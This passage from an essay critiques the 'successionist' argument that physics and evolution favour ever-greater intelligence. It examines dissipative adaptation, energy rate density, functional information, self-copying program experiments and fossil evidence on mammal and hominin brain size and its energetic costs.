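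England has been careful about this. In a 2015 paper, quoted by a commenter on the online essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, he wrote that it "should seem like too simple an idea to be true", and warned that rare paths releasing very little heat can upset the averages. He and two colleagues have simulated a toy chemistry in which particles settled into structures that absorbed more energy than usual, so the effect can happen, but this doesn't establish that it always does. England also worked out how much heat a self-copying RNA molecule gives off, a result that *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019) summarises. Releasing this heat is a requirement for replication, but it doesn't cause anything to replicate.

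Guillaume Verdon and his co-author drew much broader conclusions from this work. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into more disorder. England's equation does contain an exponential, but it compares a change with its reversal. It can't compare one future with another, such as a galaxy full of AI with a galaxy full of bacteria, which is the comparison Verdon needs.

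His next steps add claims that don't follow from thermodynamics. After describing intelligence as a faster form of dissipative adaptation, he treats capitalism as a form of intelligence because markets direct resources to whatever makes good use of them. He argues that regulation suppresses the variety that adaptation needs, and draws the moral conclusion that people should have "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and speed it up.

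Intelligence doesn't even reliably increase dissipation. People have used their intelligence to burn huge amounts of fuel, but also to insulate houses and design lamps that waste less electricity. A forest fire, which requires no intelligence, turns stored energy into heat faster than a forest full of intelligent animals would.

### Energy per kilogram

The Harvard astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed a simpler measure, *energy rate density*, which is the power flowing through a system divided by its mass:

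$$\Phi = \frac{P}{M}$$

The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, which works out to 0.00019 watts per kilogram. A 70-kilogram person at rest uses about 80 watts, or 1.1 watts per kilogram, which is about 6,000 times the Sun's figure.

Chaisson considers this a universal measure of complexity. The science writer Michael Chorost (2012) gives some of his figures, which convert to 0.3 to 0.6 watts per kilogram for a houseplant, 2 for a human, 4 for a hunter-gatherer society and 200 for a technological one. When Chaisson plots such scores against the date each kind of system first appeared, the line goes up. A successionist could extend the line to AI, since computer chips use a lot of power for their weight.

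The line looks less impressive once other things go on the graph. These are rough figures:

| System | Power (watts) | Mass (kg) | Watts per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 16 | 1.4 | 11 |
| Human heart | 7 | 0.33 | 21 |
| One gram of fast-growing bacteria | 0.5 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Car engine at full power | 100,000 | 150 | 670 |
| Electric kettle | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |

Bacteria appeared more than three billion years ago, so life probably exceeded the human brain's score long before brains existed. Most bacteria in nature grow slowly and would score much lower, so a defender of Chaisson could reasonably use an average instead, but that wouldn't answer the objections about the heart and the kettle.

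The score for technological societies has a different problem. At 200 watts per kilogram, a 60-kilogram person would account for 12,000 watts, which is close to an average American's share of national energy use. So the calculation appears to divide energy use by the weight of the people alone, leaving out their cars, roads and buildings. Human-made objects weigh about a trillion tonnes in total, and the world uses about 20 trillion watts. Including the objects lowers the score to about 0.02 watts per kilogram, which is well below the score for a houseplant.

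Energy rate density measures how fast something uses energy per unit of mass. It doesn't rank intelligent things above unintelligent ones, so it doesn't support step 2 of the successionist argument.

### How rare is something that works?

Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, call Chaisson's energy-based account incomplete and propose a law about information instead. The team includes the astrobiologist Michael Wong and the mineralogist Robert Hazen. Their measure, *functional information*, comes from the biologist Jack Szostak, who suggested in 2003 that biologists should ask how rare it is for a molecule to do a particular job at least as well as the one in front of them:

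$$I = -\log_2 F$$

*F* is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform the function at least that well, and *I* is in bits. For example, an RNA strand ten units long, with four possible types of unit, can be arranged in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. One function it might perform is sticking to a particular molecule. If half of all strands stick at least weakly, sticking weakly takes 1 bit of functional information. If 1,024 strands stick strongly, *F* is 1/1,024 and sticking strongly takes 10 bits. If a single strand sticks best, it has 20 bits, the most a strand of this length can have.

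Szostak tried this with real RNA, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) describes. He made many strands, selected those that bound to a target, mutated them slightly and repeated the process. The functional information of the selected strands rose towards the theoretical maximum. In 2007, he and Hazen also saw it rise, sometimes in sudden jumps, in a computer simulation of evolving algorithms.

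The proposed law is that functional information will increase whenever many different arrangements of a system undergo selection for one or more functions. Wong and colleagues use "selection" for anything that makes some arrangements last longer than others, so it covers stars and rocks as well as animals. The usual example is minerals. *宇宙究竟在走向有序还是无序？* (王, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that the number of minerals grew from one in the early universe, a tiny form of diamond, to about 6,000 on Earth today.

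Wong and colleagues argue that intelligence can help an organism to persist. An organism that remembers its surroundings can predict what will happen next, and one that can imagine things it has never met can prepare for them. When two such organisms compete, each can push the other to process more information, and Wong and colleagues suggest that consciousness could be one result. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a sympathetic review, lists the emergence of cognition among the trends that fit the law. Quanta Magazine concludes that if the law is right, intelligent life should be widespread in the universe.

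I don't think the law itself gets anywhere near that far.

The law of increasing functional information applies to whichever function selection favours, which need not be intelligence. Wong and colleagues accept that selection can remove some functions while functional information rises for the one it favours. The myxozoans, which lost their nerves as they became parasites, could therefore be an example of the law. The argument about memory and prediction is an argument about natural selection, and it holds only where the benefits of those abilities outweigh their disadvantages.

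The law also comes close to being true by definition. Selection means that better performers replace worse ones, and the better the performance, the smaller the fraction of arrangements that can match it. According to the Yicai article, the computer scientist Hector Zenil makes the related argument that no new law is needed because the existing theory of algorithms already predicts the rise.

Other critics say that the law is untestable. Sara Walker, who helped to develop a rival measure of complexity called assembly theory, told Quanta Magazine that she couldn't see what an experiment would look for or how anyone would control it. Hazen concedes that nobody can calculate functional information for most physical objects, or even for one living cell. He compares this to the asteroid belt, which spacecraft cross safely even though nobody can calculate its exact motions. The comparison makes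 the law seem more testable than it is, because astronomers can check their approximations by observing the asteroids.

Wong and colleagues suggest one test. On Saturn's moon Titan, chemical reactions might produce graphene, a form of carbon that can store hydrogen and so might help renew the methane the reactions depend on. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission could look for it. Finding graphene would be some evidence for selection without life, but would have no bearing on intelligence. Hazen and Wong have since made their case in a book, *Time's Second Arrow* (2026), which Publishers Weekly called "appealing but underwhelming".

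The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch makes the harshest criticism in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025). He sees no evidence that natural selection constantly pushes organisms towards complexity, and plenty against it. For example, cells with nuclei have more elaborate machinery for making proteins than bacteria do, but they don't make proteins faster or more accurately, and they grow more slowly. Lynch thinks extra complexity builds up mainly in small populations, where selection is too weak to remove it. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who quotes Lynch at length in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), agrees with nearly all of this but thinks more lineages have become complex than Lynch allows. Lynch's evidence is a serious problem for anyone who expects the law to produce ever more complex organisms, but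 less of a problem for the formula, which is about functions.

Another biologist, Root-Bernstein, objected in 2024 that simple organisms are everywhere. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered that their law allows simple things to persist, and that bacteria look simpler than they are because most live in communities that share nutrients and divide work. They added that they had never claimed any "objective moral value" for functional information, so a successionist who uses their law to support step 2 cannot also cite them in support of step 5.

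### Programs that copy themselves

Natural selection cannot begin until something replicates, and a group at Google has watched replication start on a computer. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a virtual "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 characters. Only ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions, such as "copy this character" or "move one place left". In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it in two again. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner. The set-up did not reward copying or any other behaviour.

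In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Lucky starts can't explain many of these takeovers, because only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover in the first 128 rounds. Switching off random mutations made little difference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

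A later paper from an overlapping team weakens that conclusion. The original experiments could detect self-copying programs only once they had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that can spot a single one, and counted how many programs they had to check before the first appeared:

| Method | Average number of programs checked |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5,000,000 |
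| Random strings, all characters equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, half of the characters instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more useful character added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction was about six times better than blind chance at producing replicators, but more than fifty times worse than well-chosen chance. The second comparison is a little unfair, because the extra character helps a program start copying in the right place, which the researchers knew when they added it. Still, the soup is not especially good at producing replicators. Interaction matters more after a replicator appears, because a program can only copy itself into another program it meets.

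The result also depends on the programming language. In a version of the language Forth, where a single instruction can copy itself, self-copying programs took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one kind of instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. When the researchers added a hand-written one, it often took over quickly, so such programs can survive in SUBLEQ. But the shortest one they managed to write was 60 characters long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, which may be too long to arise by chance. Nobody knows whether the chemistry of the early Earth was more like Forth or more like SUBLEQ.

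These experiments are good evidence that replication can begin without a designer or a goal. Agüera y Arcas has since argued for a future symbiosis between humans and AI, but the programs in the soup did nothing that resembles learning. They competed and changed, and some kinds coexisted for a long time. In one version, very short replicators sometimes appeared and were more stable than long ones. The experiments would support a law of rising intelligence only if the programs went on to solve new kinds of problems, in most runs and in many programming languages.

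None of these four lines of research predicts intelligence in particular. Bacteria have no nerve cells, yet they also release heat, use energy quickly, perform difficult functions and copy themselves. Any evidence that life tends towards intelligence will have to come from the history of animals with brains.

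## Have brains grown over the history of animals?

Nerve cells rarely fossilise, but a mammal's brain nearly fills its skull, so the space inside is a good guide to the brain's size. Palaeontologists used to make casts of that space and now usually measure it with X-ray scans. Together with the brains of living animals, these measurements are the best evidence on step 1 of the successionist argument, the claim that life shows a trend towards greater intelligence. They are evidence about size, though, and whether brains have grown depends on how one measures size.

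### Weight, ratio or number of cells

The simplest measure is weight. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a range for living mammals from less than 0.1 grams in the Etruscan shrew to about 9 kilograms in the sperm whale. Large animals tend to have large brains whether or not they are clever, so the neuroscientist Harry Jerison proposed the *encephalisation quotient*, or EQ. It divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for a mammal of its size, with both masses in grams:

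$$\text{EQ} = \frac{\text{brain mass}}{0.12 \times (\text{body mass})^{2/3}}$$

For a 65 kg person, the expected brain weight is 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 grams. A human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, for an EQ of about 7. A typical living mammal has an EQ of about 1. Mammals from the age of the dinosaurs had an EQ of about 0.25, a figure that *Necdin*, a paper about a protein in nerve cells, takes from Jerison.

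The same formula gives these scores, using rough average weights:

| Animal | Brain (g) | Body (kg) | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,350 | 65 | 7.0 |
| Capuchin monkey | 70 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Gorilla | 480 | 120 | 1.6 |
| African elephant | 4,600 | 5,000 | 1.3 |
| Sperm whale | 7,800 | 35,000 | 0.6 |
| Mouse | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

When brain weight is corrected for body size, humans rank first, but the rest of the ranking is odd. Capuchins score well above gorillas, although great apes generally do better than monkeys in laboratory tests. A sperm whale scores about the same as a mouse. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2007 comparison by Robert Deaner and colleagues, which found that uncorrected brain weight predicts the abilities of non-human primates better than corrected brain weight does.

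One reason is that body weight changes for reasons unrelated to thinking. A person who goes from 65 to 90 kg drops from an EQ of 7.0 to 5.6 without becoming any less intelligent. Fossils add another problem because researchers have to estimate body weight from bones. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* (Waugh and Thewissen, 2021) found that earlier researchers had used different methods for early and later whales, which created a false pattern in the whales' EQ.

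Counting neurons avoids the problem of body weight. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 living species and concluded that neurons became more widely spaced as the brains of early mammals grew. Primates pack their neurons almost as tightly in a large brain as in a small one, so an extra gram of primate brain usually adds more neurons. But the total number can also mislead, because where the neurons are matters. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Its cerebral cortex, the part most involved in reasoning, has about a third as many as ours. Nobody can count the neurons of a fossil, so the historical evidence is nearly all about brain size.

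### Bodies before brains

In the nineteenth century the palaeontologists Édouard Lartet and Othniel Marsh noticed that ancient mammals had smaller brains than modern ones. Biologists turned this into the Marsh–Lartet rule, which holds that mammal brains have tended to grow relative to their bodies over time. For a long time palaeontologists had few good skulls from the Paleocene, the ten million years after the mass extinction that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago.

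New fossils from New Mexico and Colorado helped fill the gap. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues combined 34 new scans with earlier data. The sample included 28 specimens from the Paleocene and 96 from the following epoch, the Eocene, according to SABC News. The team measured the whole brain and several of its parts, and corrected for body size and for how closely the species were related.

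After the extinction, mammals' brains got bigger, but their bodies grew faster, so Paleocene mammals had smaller brains for their size than mammals that had lived alongside the dinosaurs. Relative brain size did not rise until the Eocene, between 56 and 34 million years ago, when it rose separately in several groups, including primates, rodents, carnivores and hoofed mammals. Much of the growth was in the neocortex, which combines information from the senses, and in a region that helps control eye movements. The parts that handle smell came to take up a smaller share of the brain.

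Bertrand and colleagues suggest that mammals first grew larger to fill the roles dinosaurs had left empty, and that bigger brains became useful once those roles were full and competition increased. They think large brains would probably have been a disadvantage just after the asteroid hit, because they use so much energy (University of Edinburgh, *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out*, 2022).

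The growth of mammals' brains in the Paleocene is weak evidence of steady progress in intelligence, even if absolute brain weight predicts ability better than relative size does. The regions for smell and eye movement didn't expand relative to the rest of the brain. Bertrand and colleagues infer that most of the growth was in regions that control the body, which a larger animal needs more of without being any more intelligent.

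### Thirty lines or one curve

EQ assumes that a single rule links brain and body size in all mammals. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, using 107 extinct and 1,311 living species. They looked for points in the mammal family tree where the relationship changed, and found 30 different relationships. In the one they trace back to the earliest mammals, a doubling of body weight goes with a brain about 40% heavier. Among great apes, the figure is 17%. Among hominins (humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees), brain weight more than doubles when body weight doubles.

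The mammals with the largest brains evolved them in different ways. Elephants evolved much larger bodies while their brains grew even faster. In early toothed whales, both the brain and the body probably shrank, but the body shrank more. Only dolphins and hominins evolved larger brains while their bodies became smaller. Seals and sea lions evolved a wide range of body sizes after their ancestors took to the water, but their brain sizes did not vary as much. Smaers and colleagues conclude that relative brain size often changes because body size changes, without selection for intelligence.

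But they also found that bats, marsupials, shrews, hedgehogs and most rodents seem to descend from ancestors whose brains became smaller relative to their bodies. These groups contain well over half of all living mammal species.

Some of those 30 relationships may not be real. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, analysed 1,504 species and found that one curve fits mammals better than a separate straight line for each major group. On a straight line (with both weights on logarithmic scales), every doubling of body weight adds the same percentage to brain weight. On the curve, that percentage shrinks as animals get bigger, so comparing very large mammals with a straight line makes them look less brainy than they are. However, they compared their curve with lines for ten groups, not with all 30 of the earlier relationships, so the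 two studies don't fully settle which of the 30 are real.

The same team has since found the curve far beyond mammals, in a study of 4,679 species that included birds, reptiles, fish and insects (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025, *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*). A straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg for a sperm whale. The curve predicts about 7 kg, much closer to the actual 7.8 kg. So the whale's poor score in the table above comes mostly from the straight-line formula.

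Venditti and colleagues then used the curve to test the Marsh–Lartet rule. They estimated how fast relative brain size had changed on each branch of the family tree, and added up the change between the common ancestor and each living species. If brains had shrunk as often as they grew, the species that changed most would include both large-brained and small-brained ones. If those species instead have the largest brains, most of the change must have been growth.

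Across all mammals, more change did go with larger brains. But when the team looked at the groups separately, they found a significant trend only in primates, carnivores and rodents. The other mammals showed no trend even when analyzed together. Venditti and colleagues conclude that the Marsh–Lartet rule is "a particularity of only a few orders".

That understates the result a little. The three orders contain about half of the species in the sample, because there are so many kinds of rodent. A trend that broad is far from universal, but it isn't an isolated exception either. But the rodent finding fits badly with the evidence from Smaers and colleagues that most rodents descend from ancestors whose brains became relatively smaller. The two findings could both be right if relative brain size fell early in rodent evolution and rose later.

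Older work with fossils also found that brain growth varied widely between groups of mammals. In *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, Shultz and Dunbar compared the brain sizes of 511 living and fossil species with the dates when the species appeared, and found that growth was associated with living in social groups. Change is also uneven within the orders that show a trend. *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size* reports that among land carnivores, change in relative brain size sped up particularly in the dog family.

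### Primates and the human line

The trend toward larger brains is strongest in primates. Venditti and colleagues estimate that brains grew on more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, while bodies grew on less than 65%. This looks like a driven trend, in the sense used for complexity.

Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010), in *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, reached a similar conclusion from 37 living and 23 extinct primates. They found a clear upward trend in brain size, both absolute and relative, but none in body size. Including fossils greatly changed their estimates of ancestral brain size. In one analysis, they estimated that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had a brain of about 425 grams with fossils included, but about 570 grams without them, because the huge human brain pulled the estimate up. Venditti and colleagues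 inferred ancestral brain sizes from living species, so their results should be treated with some caution.

The human branch added more grams of brain than any other primate branch, almost four times as many as the runner-up, the branch leading to orangutans. But Montgomery and colleagues rank its percentage increase only seventh. Venditti and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that relative brain size changed 23 times faster in the lineage leading to humans than the background rate for mammals. Part of the gap arises because the first comparison is with other primates, which also changed quickly, and the second is with mammals in general, but the methods probably account for some of it too.

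Biologists also disagree about whether large brains in primates evolved later than large bodies. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* proposes that species first evolved larger bodies as a defence against predators, and some later evolved larger brains and lived in larger groups instead. It puts the switch at two million years in one genus and eight million in another. Venditti and colleagues think such apparent lags arise from fitting straight lines to a curved relationship.

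Hominin fossils are plentiful enough to show how the growth happened. The earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres, and the average for *Homo sapiens* reached 1,499 millilitres during the last ice age, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. New species might have appeared with larger brains that then stayed much the same size, or brains might have grown gradually within each species.

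In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues tried to separate changes in brain size within species from changes between species. They gathered measurements from 285 skulls and built 1,000 versions of the data, slightly varying the dates, body weights and species labels to allow for uncertainty about them. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members. After accounting for this and for body size, the team found no further trend from one species to the next. Brain size increased faster within later species, and fastest within Neanderthals.

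That fits selection for larger brains over a long period, perhaps because language, tools or social life made each increase more useful than the last. But *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* identifies long periods in the same record when brain size stayed the same, both within regions and across Africa, Europe and Asia, and calls it doubtful that competition within species could have produced them. The disagreement is partly about how fossils are classified. If an anthropologist splits one slowly changing population into an early species and a late one, brain growth within a species is counted as a difference between species. Püschel and colleagues tried several classifications and got much the same result, which makes their case stronger.

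The statistical evidence for an upward push is weaker than the size of the change suggests. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compares several models of how hominin brains changed relative to bodies. The best model includes both acceleration and an upward direction, but one with acceleration alone does almost as well. Hominins are a small branch with few species, so even a fourfold increase can't firmly rule out chance as a factor.

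### Brains that shrank

Even primate brains did not always grow. Montgomery and colleagues estimate that brain weight fell on 10 of the 70 branches they studied, including several leading to marmosets and lemurs. The body also shrank on all 10, usually by more. A mouse lemur's brain is smaller than its ancestors' brains were but larger relative to its body, so whether its brain grew or shrank depends on the measure. Relative brain size fell on only three branches.

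The most famous case is *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until roughly 50,000 years ago. *Homo floresiensis Contextualized* gives its brain size as 380 to 430 cubic centimetres, about the same as a chimpanzee's. Some researchers thought the best skeleton belonged to a modern human with a growth disorder. That became much harder to believe after excavators on the island found similarly small jaws and teeth from about 700,000 years ago, long before modern humans existed.

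*Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications* argues from the teeth that *H. floresiensis* descended from *Homo erectus* on Java, whose brain was about twice as large. Others trace it to an earlier hominin whose brain was already small, in which case its brain would have shrunk less. Montgomery and colleagues checked whether shrinkage on this scale would be unusual for a primate. For most of the ancestors they considered, the decrease was within the range of other primates if *H. floresiensis* weighed about 16 kg, but not if it weighed 32 kg.

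Archaeologists have found many stone tools in the same cave deposits. Most researchers think *H. floresiensis* made them, with a brain a third the size of a modern human's. *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, had a brain of only 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. It may have inherited its small brain from its ancestors, but it still survived into a time when other hominins had brains more than twice that size.

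The brains of other mammals have shrunk on islands too, including those of hippos and elephants. *Myotragus*, a goat-like animal that lived on Mallorca with no predators, had a brain about half the size expected for its body. Brains have also shrunk for other reasons. In 2005 Kamran Safi and two colleagues found that relative brain size had fallen in some lineages of bats and risen in others. The decreases tended to occur in bats with wings suited to fast flight in the open, where extra weight is a disadvantage and there are fewer obstacles to avoid. Bats make up about a fifth of mammal species, and Venditti and colleagues find that their relative brain size has changed two and a half times more slowly than the mammal average.

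Domestication usually makes brains smaller. Pigs have brains about a third smaller than those of wild boar of the same body weight, and dogs' brains are roughly a quarter smaller than wolves'. These comparisons have the same problems as EQ, because breeders have changed animals' bodies so much. Captive animals don't need to flee or search for food as wild ones do, and breeders have favoured calm animals. The change can reverse. Ann-Kathrin Pohle and colleagues reported in 2023 that the descendants of American mink that escaped from fur farms in Poland regained nearly all the lost brain size within about 50 generations.

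Human brains may also have shrunk. Montgomery and colleagues cite an estimate that human brains have become about 10% smaller since late in the last ice age, while bodies shrank too. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and three colleagues analysed 985 skulls and dated the decrease to the past 3,000 years. They suggested that each person needed a smaller brain once people could share knowledge and write it down.

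Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed this in 2022. They pointed out that more than half of the skulls came from the past century, and only 23 came from the period when the decrease was supposed to have happened. Those 23 were from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where complex societies arose at different times. Their own analysis found no decrease since our species began. DeSilva and his colleagues replied in 2023 that many independent measurements show a decrease, whatever its exact date. They are probably right, since *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also accepts that there was a decrease, but 23 scattered skulls are far too few to link it to the invention of writing. Either way, people developed mathematics, science and computers without any increase in brain size.

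### The case for a general trend

The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Rospars made the best-known recent case in 2013, in *Trends in the evolution of life, brains and intelligence*. Several leading biologists had argued that intelligence on other planets must be extremely rare because evolution has no direction. Rospars replied that measurements of living things, including the size of brains and the number and size of their parts, show real and general trends. He thought critics had focused too much on complexity, which is hard to define, and neglected traits that biologists can measure.

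Later evidence supports him in some ways. Relative brain size rose separately in several groups of mammals during the Eocene, and birds evolved large brains independently of mammals. *Brain evolution in Proboscidea (Mammalia, Afrotheria) across the Cenozoic* reports that brains heavier than 700 grams are rare, but have evolved in whales, elephants and hominins, which are only distantly related. The fact that brains grew in many lineages, rather than just one, suggests that larger brains often bring some advantage.

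Extinction may add to the trend. The archaic mammals of the Paleocene and Eocene had smaller brains than the groups that outlasted them. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 that died out around the end of the last ice age or since, and found that species with larger brains were more likely to survive, after adjusting for body size and evolutionary relationships. If this happened often, extinction alone could raise average brain size.

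Large brains may not often protect species from extinction. Human hunters probably caused many of the extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied, and flexible behaviour is especially useful against a new and clever predator. Large-brained animals also tend to grow up slowly and produce few young. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues found the opposite pattern in primates, with more intelligent species tending to last for a shorter time, though they also split into new species more often. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they had to estimate the intelligence of extinct primates from brain size.

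Rospars is right that the trends are real, but whether they are general depends on which animals one counts. Maximum brain size has certainly risen, and whales have the heaviest brains. Whale brains passed 700 grams about 32 million years ago, some 30 million years before hominin brains did. The average brain size of mammals has also risen since its low point in the Paleocene, at least relative to body size.

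But mammals are less than half of one per cent of the animal species that biologists have named. Most of the rest are insects and other invertebrates, whose brains rarely fossilize, and there is no good evidence that their average brain size has increased. Sponges still have no neurons, so the minimum hasn't risen.

The record is therefore best described as rises in brain size in some branches, most consistently in primates, with falls in others and long periods of little change. That supports a modest version of step 1, about certain mammals and birds, but not a law that applies to all animals, or even to all mammals, since bats have been evolving for more than 50 million years and show no sustained trend towards larger brains.

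## When does natural selection favour intelligence?

We would expect the mixed record of brain growth if intelligence has serious drawbacks, as antlers and thick shells do. Such a trait spreads where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks and tends to shrink where they don't. A successionist who wants to explain the trend by a law therefore needs the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks nearly everywhere, and biologists have measured enough of both to say whether they do.

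Suppose a better brain lets an animal live longer by a fraction *b*, but leaves it with fewer offspring per season by a fraction *c*. It will leave more offspring over its life than its rivals only if:

$$(1 + b)(1 - c) > 1$$

An animal that loses 10% of its offspring each season has to live at least 11% longer to make up for it.

### What a brain costs

The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *From fossils to mind*. In children, when the brain is forming connections fastest, it uses more than 60% of the body's resting energy. Other primates spend 8–10% of their energy on their brains and most other mammals 3–5%, according to *Understanding Human Physiological Limitations and Societal Pressures in Favor of Overeating*.

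Animals also can't cut the brain's energy supply when food runs out, though they can burn fat and even muscle. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* explains that the brain needs constant energy, and that interrupting the supply usually does lasting harm to a growing animal.

Brains also take time to grow. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) compared 474 species and found that mammals with larger brains for their size have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. Humans are a partial exception. Hunter-gatherer mothers typically give birth every three or four years, compared with every five or six for chimpanzees. *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* attributes the shorter gap to the food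 and childcare that other adults provide.

### How humans paid for theirs

In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the *expensive-tissue hypothesis*, which would explain how the human brain could grow without the body using more energy overall. Guts, like brains, use a lot of energy, and humans have small guts for their size. Aiello and Wheeler suggested that our ancestors could manage with a smaller gut once they ate richer food. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* describes how the energy saved was supposed to fuel the brain.

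The idea has not held up well as a general rule. Ana Navarrete and two colleagues examined 100 mammal species in 2011, including 23 primates, and found no tendency for the gut, or any other organ that uses a lot of energy, to be smaller in larger-brained species. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* reports that the team did find less body fat in larger-brained mammals. This may be because fat and cleverness are alternative ways to survive a food shortage.

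Humans also use more energy than other apes. In *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, Pontzer, Brown and colleagues (2016) measured energy use by giving people and apes water containing rare isotopes and tracking how quickly the isotopes left the body. After adjusting for body size and activity, they found that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. A human brain uses about 330 kilocalories a day. A chimpanzee's brain weighs less than a third as much, so if it uses energy at the same rate per gram, the difference is about 230 kilocalories. The extra energy humans use covers this difference and leaves some for reproduction.

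Most biologists now prefer a broader version called the *expensive brain hypothesis*. *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs* explains that, under this hypothesis, an animal can meet the energy needs of a larger brain either by taking in more energy or by using less for something else, such as growth or reproduction. An animal that can do neither will keep a small brain, even if a larger one would be useful.

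The average bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as heavy as that of a cold-blooded vertebrate of the same size. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) compared brain size with newborn size in 2,580 species and with body temperature in 1,059. Larger brains went with larger newborns and with warmer bodies, and the two together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. Among cold-blooded species that abandon their eggs, newborn size made no difference to brain size, probably because a tiny hatchling has to grow fast to avoid being eaten and can't spare the energy for a large brain.

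These are correlations, and larger brains may also have made animals better parents. Song and colleagues point out that some fish have more complicated social lives than the mammals with the simplest social lives, yet have much smaller brains. Fish have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve larger ones, so the benefits of intelligence can't fully explain which animals have it.

### Breeding cleverer fish

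Breeding experiments can separate cause from effect, which is hard to do by comparing species. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues began with three separate populations of guppies, small tropical fish, with 75 breeding pairs in each. They let each pair breed, then dissected the parents and weighed their brains. In each population, the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains relative to body length founded a large-brained line, and the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest founded a small-brained line. After two generations of selection, brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines.

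To test learning, the team showed female guppies a card with two symbols and another with four, and put food beside only one. They then removed the food and watched which card each fish swam to first. The large-brained females did better than the small-brained ones but had about 19% fewer offspring. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts, especially the males. So the expensive-tissue hypothesis held in guppies, although it fails as a general rule for mammals.

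The psychologist Susan Healy and the biologist Candy Rowe doubted the learning result. They suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, or that the large-brained ones might have preferred one number of symbols from the start. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the fish got no other food and all ate every day, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in preference. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a later experiment on 96 females from the seventh generation of the same lines, whose brain size had differed by about 15% in the fifth. The researchers kept switching which choice earned the reward. The large-brained fish learned and remembered better, which supports Kotrschal and colleagues, but they were no more likely to work out the rule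 that the reward would switch.

Whether a larger brain benefited the fish depended on where they lived. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in six artificial streams, each stocked with 800 guppies and, six weeks later, a predatory pike cichlid. Thirteen weeks after the predators arrived, 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Large brains did not improve survival among the males, perhaps because the large-brained males were also more colourful and easier for the cichlid to see.

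Small-brained guppies, however, outlived large-brained ones when kept alone with plenty of food and no predators. In *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019), the small-brained fish lived for 1,274 days on average and the large-brained fish for 1,044.

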